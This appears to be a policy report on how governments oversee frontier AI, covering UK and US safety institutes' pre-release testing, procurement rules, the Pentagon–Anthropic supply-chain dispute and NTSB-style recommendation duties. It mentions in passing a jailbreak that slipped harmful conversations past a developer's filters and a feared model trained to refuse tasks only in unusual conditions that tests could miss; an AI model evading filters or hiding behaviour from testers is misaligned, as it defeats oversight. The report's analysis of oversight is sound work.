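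Anthropic published a similar account that month about the filters on its Claude models. Testers from the two institutes had found, among other weaknesses, a jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations so that the filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned that part of its safeguards instead of only blocking that jailbreak.

The developers wrote these accounts themselves, when both wanted to look cooperative, and their own testers might have found some of the flaws anyway. But the repairs were changes in behaviour, which, as earlier sections showed, are much harder to document than attendance or promises. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, add that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

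The repairs were also a small burden compared with what an institute might one day request. Fixing a filter takes some engineers' time and spares the company an embarrassing failure, so the company probably gains by cooperating even without a threat. Postponing a launch by three months could lose a developer customers and investment. Neither company's account describes delaying a launch at an institute's request.

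### Late and refused access

Developers were slow to keep the promise they had made at Bletchley. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not let AISI test their newest models before release, while Google DeepMind had given it some access. Google later shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing the model in March 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments, but nobody could penalise it.

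The most serious interruption came from the US government. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) out of its pre-release tests for the first time. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official's reason for the request: "because they're American companies". The official also said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models.

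According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request also reportedly covered models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. AISI could use the public versions like anyone else, but it lost the chance to test them before launch, when a warning would have been most useful.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has no authority over companies either, but Anthropic seems to have complied. The US government had shown in June that it could use export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its models, so Anthropic had reason to think the White House could compel it if it refused a request. AISI, by contrast, could offer only useful tests and goodwill.

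On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign that the administration was softening towards international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But AISI had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks when the Politico report appeared, so the actual gap was more than a month. At the pace of releases in 2026, several frontier models appeared in that time.

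### How CAISI lost influence

CAISI kept its access to American models in 2026 but lost much of its influence. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom officials had chosen to lead it, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's new testing agreements, without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

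CAISI also had little say in the two biggest American decisions on frontier models that year: the use of export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Chris Fall, who took over as CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and his office seems to have tested it a few days before it went offline. But Transformer concludes that those tests had little effect on the outcome. The people who mattered were those the president listened to, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and former White House adviser David Sacks.

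This account comes partly from unnamed sources, and Transformer argues for a stronger CAISI. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds a lot of AI safety research. Even so, the removal of a director and the end of published reports strongly suggest that CAISI lost standing. They also show why having technical experts was not enough, since CAISI could tell officials what a model could do but nobody had to consult it before deciding.

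CAISI may yet recover some influence. Transformer reported that it was expected to play a "crucial" part in the administration's voluntary standards for AI models. However, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published its voluntary testing framework in September, a month after finalising it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) explains that the White House may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could take over some of the work CAISI hoped to do.

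### The international network

Other governments followed the UK and US. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten more countries. An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. A small institute can learn from the others' methods, and a developer might prefer one shared test to ten slightly different ones.

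In their first joint exercise, the members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, a tendency to invent facts, and performance in several languages. They found that apparently minor differences in how each institute ran the same test could change the result. In 2025 they tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. In a third exercise, they tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

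These exercises improved the institutes' methods, but they did not lead to any known change in a model. They showed that a model found safe in English may not be equally safe in Swahili, which governments might not have realized before. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so the institutes didn't need a developer's permission, but there was also no unreleased model to fix.

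AISI's software may have spread good practice more effectively than the meetings. AISI publishes Inspect, a free tool for building and running tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes use it, including the American one. Institutes adopt it because, like an internet protocol, a shared tool saves them work and makes their results easier to compare, not because the network told them to.

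The network depends on its largest members' willingness to cooperate. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", which the Trump administration disliked. In September 2026, one founding member asked developers to withhold their models from another. The network had no rule against this and could not have enforced one.

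### The bills in Congress

Congress has never put CAISI into statute, so an administration can rename it, cut it back or close it. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give it a statutory basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money, so CAISI would still need an appropriation each year, like the one for up to $10 million it received in 2026.

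Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called his own figure of $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stopped the committee from going above $20 million. That sum would be a third more than CAISI had in 2026, but less than a quarter of AISI's funding on Transformer's figures. At $100 million, CAISI's funding would slightly exceed AISI's.

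With more money, CAISI could test more models at once, hire people who would otherwise work for developers, and rely less on partners such as Scale. But it already had enough expertise to test Anthropic's model before the export controls, and the people who decided on the controls seem to have given CAISI little attention.

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and perhaps a safer place to work. It would not have protected Burns unless it also limited who could remove the director. Writing CAISI's current functions into law would not require it to publish its reports, though a bill could add that requirement. The National Cyber Director held a statutory, Senate-confirmed post and still lost out to people closer to the president.

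Other proposals would move CAISI out of NIST. The committee's bill calls for a study of the idea, and some members have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War. The Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which may conflict with warning that a profitable American product is dangerous. The Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts. But NIST has a long record of working with companies without regulating them, and a developer might be more guarded with the Department of War.

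A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year, move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. By July 2026 the draft had little chance of passing that Congress, because it would have overridden many state AI laws, which most Democrats opposed.

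In the Senate, Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill (S 3952) to write CAISI into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. His Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, has since gone much further in a plan released on 7 October and described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under the plan, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Those that failed to meet them could face civil or criminal penalties.

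Cantwell's plan does not yet have legislative text. Neither the House committee's bill nor Young's had become law by October, and this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will have to be reintroduced.

The UK has not legislated either. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from government. Two years later, AISI still depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

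### Whether legal powers would end cooperation

One argument for making the institutes more independent of developers is that developers control much of the testing. A developer chooses which model to share, when and for how long, so an institute that embarrasses it may get less access next time. The institutes' publications suggest that this risk affects what they report. When AISI published its first results in May 2024, it called the five models it had tested Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It reported that all five were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but readers could not tell which products to avoid.

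CAISI was much blunter about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI concluded DeepSeek's model fell short on accuracy, security and cost. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need to stay on good terms with the company to test them. An American agency may also have had political reasons to criticise a Chinese rival.

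Many in the industry want to keep testing voluntary. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed CAISI's May 2026 agreements and praised the center as a place to convene companies "on a voluntary basis". The AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a similar position. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers and wants to work with them on practices that might later become formal standards.

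There is a good reason for keeping access voluntary, beyond the industry's dislike of rules. Developers have given the institutes versions of models without safeguards and explained how their filters work, information that would be valuable to an attacker. A law could require access to a model, but it would be hard to compel engineers to explain the model's weak points frankly. If the institute could also impose fines, a company's lawyers would want to check every answer first. CISA's leaders made the same argument about companies that report break-ins.

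An institute could have some legal power without being able to fine developers. Parliament or Congress could give it the right to test every frontier model for, say, four weeks before release, while leaving any decision to block the release to another body. The institute could then no longer lose its access for publishing something unwelcome. The law could also stop regulators from using what developers told the testers as evidence for a fine, which would give engineers less reason to withhold information.

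A compulsory test would also protect the more careful companies. A developer that gives testers four weeks may now lose customers to one that gives them three days, and no developer could gain that advantage if all had to wait. But the requirement would slow the whole industry, including the release of models that turn out to be harmless, and the delay would do the most harm when an institute had too few staff to finish on time.

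A British law might not have restored AISI's access in September 2026, because the obstacle was a request from Washington. In the earlier numerical example, a firm that would lose 10 by complying with a request did so if it saw at least a 7% chance of losing 100 by refusing. If sharing a model with the British also angered the White House, and the firm lost another 30 as a result, the chance of a British penalty would have to reach 37%. The UK could raise the penalty or threaten to keep the model off the British market, but it would then be in a dispute with the American government as well as the companies, and it might decide that winning wasn't worth that.

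Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should instead depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build up British companies that check AI systems, set requirements for testing models used in critical infrastructure, and research ways to verify what AI agents have done. This work would be useful and Washington could not easily interrupt it, but none of it would let AISI find a dangerous flaw in an American model before its release.

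American legislation would face no such conflict between governments, since the leading Western developers are American companies. But a right to test models before release might come too late. AISI warned in October 2026 that risks now emerge while developers are still building their systems. Companies use their own models for months before selling them, so an agent could break into an outside organisation's network during its developer's research, before the four weeks of testing began.

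## Government purchasing

US federal agencies spend roughly $750 billion a year on contracts. NIST and CISA control almost none of that money, but the government can refuse to buy products that don't meet a standard either agency wrote. A company that ignores the standard breaks no law and loses only the government's business. If the government buys enough of the product, the company may change it for everyone.

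### From a requirement to a changed product

Several different people have to act before a requirement reaches private buyers:

1. The oversight body writes the requirement, such as a test that encryption software has to pass. It usually controls only this step.
2. Someone with power over spending tells agencies to put the requirement in their contracts. In the US government this is usually Congress, OMB or the officials who write the federal purchasing rules.
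3. Each agency's contracting staff enforce the requirement, or quietly buy something else.
4. The vendor changes its product, builds a separate version for the government, or gives up the sale.
5. Private buyers get the improvement if the vendor sells everyone the same product.

Some invented figures show where this can fail. Suppose meeting a requirement costs any vendor $1 million. A large vendor that expects to make $10 million from federal sales will pay, while a start-up that expects $300,000 will not, even if its product is safer. Now suppose meeting the requirement also makes the product slower, which would cost the large vendor $5 million in private sales. If it can maintain a separate government version for $2 million, it will, and private buyers will still get the unchanged product.

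An office that turns another body's guidance into a purchasing requirement can also withdraw that requirement. In 2022 OMB told agencies to collect a signed form from software vendors confirming that they followed NIST's secure development practices. CISA wrote the form. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for the form, and CISA could not overrule the decision.

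### Validated cryptography

NIST first used government purchasing successfully with cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. It published security requirements for them in 1994 and set up a validation programme with the Canadian government the next year. A vendor hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module and sends a report to the programme. Government reviewers question the laboratory about anything unclear and then issue a certificate.

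The certificate matters because federal law requires agencies to follow the standard once the commerce secretary approves it. Agency heads could once waive such standards, but Congress removed that option in 2002. If an agency encrypts sensitive data with an unvalidated module, NIST considers the data unencrypted.

The tests change products. In NIST's early figures, laboratories found security flaws in 80 of 164 modules (49%) that vendors had presumably thought were ready, and the vendors had to fix the flaws to get a certificate. Apple and Microsoft build validated modules into the operating systems they sell to everyone, so private customers benefit too. But unlike the government, private customers don't have to use validated modules. In 2014 Microsoft stopped recommending the Windows setting that restricts software to validated cryptography, because the setting could break programs without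 making most customers safer.

Validation is also slow and expensive. Laboratory fees, consultants and engineering time can easily come to $100,000 for one module, and in 2023 and 2024 vendors often waited more than a year for government reviewers after the laboratory had finished. A certificate covers a particular version, so a vendor that repairs a flaw may need a new review, and until that review is finished it can sell only the flawed version as certified.

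Validation is hardest on small teams. OpenSSL, free encryption software that much of the web relies on, took about five years to get its first lasting validation, in 2007. In 2013 its developers disclosed that a bug had stopped one of the random number generators in a validated module from working. They did not fix it because changing the module would have taken too much money and effort. Purchasing rules can also spread bad standards. Nobody should have been using this generator, since researchers had warned in 2007 that its designers could have hidden a backdoor in it, but NIST did not advise against it until 2013.

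### Cloud services and FedRAMP

OMB created FedRAMP in December 2011 so that a cloud provider could go through one security assessment instead of a separate one for each agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, runs the programme. FedRAMP selects security measures from a NIST catalogue, including more than 300 for services of moderate sensitivity. An accredited assessor tests the service, an agency approves it, and other agencies can reuse the results. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022.

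OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP but did little to check that they did. GAO reported in 2019 that 15 of 24 large agencies had used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised, including one agency that used 90 of them. Even so, the number of authorisations that agencies granted through FedRAMP rose from 390 to 926 in the two years to mid-2019, so the requirement had a considerable effect despite poor enforcement.

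FedRAMP approval was expensive, with providers' estimates of the cost ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million in a 2024 GAO report. A provider also generally needed an agency to sponsor it, which was a particular problem for start-ups. They could not sell to agencies without approval, and agencies had little reason to spend staff time on a product they could not yet use. By late 2024, after 13 years, FedRAMP had approved only about 350 services.

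In March 2025 GSA began an overhaul of the programme that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and lets some providers apply without a sponsor. That July it reported approving 114 services since the previous October, more than twice as many as in the whole previous year, and cutting the wait for its final review from over a year to about five weeks. These figures show that the programme is faster, but not whether the newly approved services are as secure as those it approved more slowly.

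FedRAMP probably helps private buyers less than cryptographic validation does. Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for government customers, so a private business may never use the version the assessor tested most strictly.

### Green buildings in California

It is hard to tell whether private buyers follow the government or would have bought the same things anyway. Simcoe and Toffel (2014) tried to separate the two in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* by studying LEED, a rating scheme for environmentally friendly buildings. The non-profit that runs LEED cannot make anyone use it, but from the early 2000s some Californian cities required it for their own new buildings.

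The study covers 2001 to 2008 and leaves out cities that also imposed green rules on private developers. It compares 26 cities that adopted a policy with 180 that did not. Simcoe and Toffel matched the cities on population and on the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses, which they used as a sign of how much residents cared about the environment. After matching, the two groups were also similar in income, education and the number of solar installations.

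Each year of having a policy was associated with about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, or about 30% of the 7.4 that an average city in the weighted sample had accumulated by 2008. In cities that merely bordered an adopter, the increase was about 12%. Architects, contractors and other professionals in adopting cities were also more likely to qualify in LEED, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

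Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Developers were waiting for builders who understood LEED, and builders were waiting for enough customers to make the training worthwhile. A city's promise to buy green buildings provided those customers, and private developers could then hire the builders who had trained. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, but Simcoe and Toffel found no sign of that.

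The cities chose their own policies, so the matching may have missed differences between adopting cities and the others. When the study compared each city before and after its policy, the effect was positive but not statistically significant for adopting cities, and significant for the larger group of neighbouring cities. The main result is also large enough to be a little suspicious. Each year of having a policy added only 0.56 government buildings, so nearly four private buildings followed each extra public one. Some of those developers may already have been planning to build green, although the study found no difference in registration trends before the policies began.

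Registration also records only a developer's intention to seek certification, and doesn't show that the building saves energy. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where government buys little of the product, buyers gain little from the change, or the technology is already mature.

### The IPv6 deadlines

The government's attempts to promote IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, went much worse. In August 2005 OMB told agencies to have their main networks ready for it by 30 June 2008. Most agencies met the deadline by sending some test traffic across them, and many then left IPv6 switched off. From December 2009 federal purchasing rules required new network equipment to support it. OMB then told agencies to make their public websites available over IPv6 by 30 September 2012, but only about a fifth of the sites that NIST monitored were ready in time.

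The market had barely adopted IPv6 by late 2012, seven years after the first order, when Google measured it at only about 1% of its users. Mobile and cable companies that were running short of addresses drove much of the later growth. In November 2020 OMB was still setting deadlines for agencies, this time to run most of their devices on IPv6 alone by late 2025.

IPv6 faced the same kind of deadlock as green building, because websites and networks were waiting for each other. But an architect who learned LEED for a city hall could use that knowledge on an office block the next year, while a router with IPv6 switched off was no use to anyone else. The government had paid for the ability to use IPv6 but hardly checked whether anyone used it. Private developers also had a reason to adopt LEED, since other studies found that rents were 3–5% higher in LEED buildings, whereas network operators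 gained very little from IPv6 as long as the old addresses worked.

The purchasing rule had some value because it gave manufacturers a reason to include IPv6 in equipment they sold to everyone, and they did. But buyers had no reason to use it.

### What the government asks of AI vendors

OMB issued two AI memoranda on 3 April 2025, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The first requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who receives benefits, before using them. The second covers contracts from solicitations issued since October 2025. It tells agencies to stop vendors from training public models on the government's private data without consent, and to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor.

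That December, OMB's director issued a third memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to carry out President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to a law firm's summary, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (Crowell & Moring, 2025), agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Vendors have new duties to document and disclose how their products work, and must supply such things as an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the rules on to its own buyers in an acquisition letter the following May.

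Most large developers already publish much of this material, so the memorandum probably requires little extra work from them and changes little. OMB also told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). OMB acknowledged that when an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn will depend on whether the developer is willing to help. Neither principle concerns whether a model will help an amateur attack a hospital. A safety institute could write a requirement covering that risk, but OMB would have to adopt it.

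Federal purchases are also a small part of leading developers' business. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year at most. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $14 billion in February 2026. OpenAI had a one-year defence contract with the same $200 million ceiling, at most about 1% of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025. In August 2025 both companies offered their products to civilian agencies for $1. They evidently wanted something besides immediate income, perhaps future sales or the reputation gained from government work.

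On these figures, a developer could afford to give up a federal contract whose terms it disliked. But the government can also threaten a developer's sales to other customers, as it did with Anthropic in 2026.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to put Anthropic's model Claude on a new military platform and asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These safeguards were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

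On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions on use.

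Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed in early March.

The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that wanted a say in how it fought. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it for permission before making an exception to the company's limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the department's position for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a vendor creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

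Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. It regarded the designation as punishment for disagreeing in public.

The department later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other companies' models. The remaining concern was that Anthropic might train a future version to refuse certain military tasks. The department tests each new model before using it, but a test could miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. Any developer could train a model that way, however, so the dispute was about whether the department had good reason to trust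 Anthropic less than its competitors.

Two courts have given different answers. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), the company had to sue twice because the department had used two separate laws.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
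| Main ruling | Largely for Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
| Latest step | Permanent injunction; the government had appealed the March order | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with it. She pointed out that Michael had emailed the company the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage. But she said the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

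A D.C. Circuit ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. The majority thought the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

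The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The ban on contractors was a far bigger threat than losing the contract. Anthropic told the California court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut this. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most the company could earn in a year from its defence agreement. Anthropic still refused, saying that to give up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In terms of the earlier condition, it considered complying very harmful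 to itself, and a developer with weaker convictions or less money might well have given in.

Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions before anyone threatened to blacklist it, so ordinary purchasing also put some pressure on the company. The department could also buy from other vendors. Hegseth told Anthropic that they had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the department can keep asking every AI vendor to allow any lawful use and buy from those that agree.

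## Duties to report and duties to reply

A law can strengthen an oversight body without letting it give orders or spend money, by requiring others to report to it or answer its recommendations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a theory in which accountability requires that a body can see what someone does, make them justify it, and impose consequences if they perform badly. A duty to report lets the body see what someone does, and a duty to reply makes them justify it, but neither lets the body impose consequences. A company could meet both duties by reporting a dangerous accident on time and giving a weak reason for not preventing the next one.

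### How the transport safety board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can't write a safety rule for any of them. "We can only make recommendations," the board tells the organisations that receive them, in NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. A typical case goes like this:

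1. An aircraft operator notifies the board of an accident, which federal rules require it to do immediately.
2. Investigators gather evidence. They can inspect and test wreckage, and they can subpoena records and witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer usually lend technical staff, who work under the board's direction.
3. The board votes on a report that gives the probable cause, and sends recommendations to whoever is best placed to act on them.
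4. If a recommendation goes to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to answer it in writing. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the answer must accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse it. The Secretary has to attach a timetable for whatever the department accepts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses.
5. The board publishes the recommendation and the answer in a free online database.
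6. The board grades the answer. If it grades a refusal "Open—Unacceptable Response", it thinks it has enough evidence to ask the recipient to reconsider. It can also close the case as unacceptable when it concludes that more letters would change nothing.

This law obliges only the Secretary to reply, but the board also asks companies and states to answer within 90 days, and asks everyone to answer urgent recommendations within 30 days. Some recipients never reply, and NTSB's *Status Explanation* lists a grade the board gives to recommendations that never received a response.

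The National Transportation Safety Board can compel people to hand over evidence but not to adopt a remedy. An AI safety institute can do neither. The board's witnesses have some protection, because courts can't admit its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### How often recipients accept its recommendations

The NTSB has long advertised a high acceptance rate for its safety recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with very little change in between. A rate that steady is probably calculated from all past decisions, so a bad year would barely affect it.

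A rate for a single year can be calculated from the number of recommendations the board closed as acceptable and as unacceptable. For 2025, NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable, a rate of 90%. The NTSB web page *Safety Recommendations* gives 67 and 9 for the same year, or 88%. Counting is difficult partly because one recommendation may go to several recipients. If the board sends a recommendation to seven railways, it counts one issued but up to seven closed.

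The rate ignores recommendations that the board withdrew because the recipient talked it round, and those that events overtook. More importantly, it ignores every recommendation that is still open. The annual report's figures for 2025 show how much this matters:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Acceptance rate | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
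| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| Rest of the Transportation Department | 18 | 0 | 100% | 126 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| Everyone else | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not in the report |

The rest of the Transportation Department has a perfect acceptance rate for the year but still has 126 unsatisfactory answers outstanding. An agency can keep its acceptance rate high by avoiding outright refusals.

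Companies, states and other outside recipients accepted a larger share of the board's recommendations than the department did, although most of them have no legal duty to answer and the department does. This doesn't mean the duty is useless, because the department may receive harder requests. The board might ask an aircraft manufacturer to correct a maintenance manual but ask the FAA to write a rule for a whole industry.

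The FAA's longer record is mixed. *Up in the Air* (Featherston, Sterman and colleagues) analysed the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation recommendations since 2000, of which 1,396 went to the FAA. Nearly a quarter of those ended with a response the board judged unacceptable or were replaced by a newer recommendation after another crash. Some of these aren't refusals, since the board also replaces a recommendation when it thinks of a better one. But in 2016 the board asked for flight data recorders and monitoring on charter and other for-hire flights, and it has since repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people.

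The FAA has a reasonable defence. Randy Babbitt, who ran it from 2009 to 2011, told Featherston and colleagues that its rules have to pass a cost-benefit analysis, while the board can recommend whatever it thinks would improve safety. If that's right, an acceptance rate of 100% would be a bad sign, because it would mean that either the board had stopped recommending expensive changes or the FAA was no longer weighing their costs against their benefits.

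### Fifty years of asking for train control

Positive train control automatically brakes a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The board first called for it after two commuter trains collided near Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969. Railways met the final deadline for installing it in December 2020. By then the board had investigated 154 accidents, including Darien, that the system could have prevented and that killed 305 people (NTSB, 2021).

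Persistence wasn't enough to get the system built. The board had put it on its list of most wanted improvements in some form almost every year since 2001, as the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* recounts. But railways installed it because Congress ordered them to in 2008, about a month after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. Cost was a large part of the delay. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote the rule Congress had demanded, it estimated that the system would cost about 20 times what its safety benefits were worth. The technology of 1970 was also inadequate, so a lack of will doesn't explain all 50 years of delay.

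Still, the board's long record of accidents probably shaped what Congress did after Chatsworth. Legislators who want to act quickly after a disaster need a specific proposal, and the board had one ready, with evidence to support it.

Something similar has happened since January 2025, when an army helicopter hit a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The board made urgent recommendations that March, and it says the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. Progress on the 50 recommendations in its final report has been slower. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reported that the board had found 11 of the FAA's 33 answers unsatisfactory. One of these answers was about requiring ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast.

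The board's chairwoman had already taken the matter to Congress in July 2026, when she complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that the country was no closer to closing many of the gaps behind the collision, and urged legislators to settle their differences over a bill. In November House and Senate lawmakers agreed on ADS-B In requirements but were still negotiating over military aviation (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). The families of the 67 victims were also pressing for action, so the agreement was not due to the board alone. But the FAA's written answers made it easy to see where the agency disagreed, and Congress could then overrule it on that point.

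### A count with a deadline

GAO, Congress's auditor, also benefits from a duty to reply. The head of an agency has 180 days to tell congressional committees what the agency has done about GAO's recommendations. GAO mainly tracks the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented four years after it made them. That share has been around three-quarters in most recent years, and it was 70% in fiscal year 2024.

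GAO and the NTSB count adoptions differently, so GAO's 70% isn't necessarily worse than the NTSB's 90%. Suppose a body makes 100 recommendations and, four years later, recipients have adopted 60, refused 10 and are still considering the other 30. The NTSB calculation divides adoptions by final decisions, which gives 60 out of 70, or 86%. GAO's method divides them by all recommendations, which gives 60%. GAO's method is the better test of a duty to reply because an agency that replies and then does nothing lowers the rate.

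Both bodies judge their own success, and either could improve its score by asking for less. Agencies also adopt some recommendations for changes they would have made anyway. GAO can do little when an agency openly disagrees. The National Cyber Director's office, for example, declined for years to publish cost estimates for its strategy.

### Review without either duty

In May 2021 Joe Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, which its supporters compared to the National Transportation Safety Board. It brought together senior officials and industry experts, all of whom had other jobs. It had no subpoena power, so companies could decline to talk to it, and nobody had to answer its recommendations. Congress had not written the board into law.

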